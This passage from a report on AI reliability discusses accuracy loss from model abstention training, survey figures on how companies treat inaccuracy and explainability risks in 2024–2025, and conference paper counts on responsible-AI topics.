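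The abstention results are more relevant, because Asaria and colleagues measured the same models before and after training. Even there, some of the loss in correct answers is avoidable. It occurs only when a model abstains on questions it would have got right, which a better measure of confidence would make less common.

### What companies and researchers attend to

The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 about the AI risks they considered relevant and those they were actively working to reduce:

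| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Working to reduce, 2024 | Working to reduce, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |

In 2025, inaccuracy was the risk that most companies considered relevant, and almost as many were working to reduce it. For explainability, the share of companies working to reduce the risk was 13 percentage points lower than the share that considered it relevant, and both shares had fallen slightly.

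These are companies' descriptions of their own work, collected by a consultancy that sells advice on AI. The survey had no respondents from China. A company could count anything from a written warning to a full testing programme as an effort to reduce inaccuracy. "Inaccuracy" may include fabrication, and consistency was not a separate option. "Explainability" is broader than faithfulness, so a company could address it by making explanations easier to read.

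Stanford HAI used keywords to sort papers on responsible AI from six leading conferences into four topics that can overlap. Transparency and explainability was the largest topic in 2023, with 393 papers. By 2025 it had grown only to 405, while security and safety had risen from 276 to 641. The count has no separate topic for factuality or consistency, and it doesn't separate papers on faithfulness from other work on transparency.
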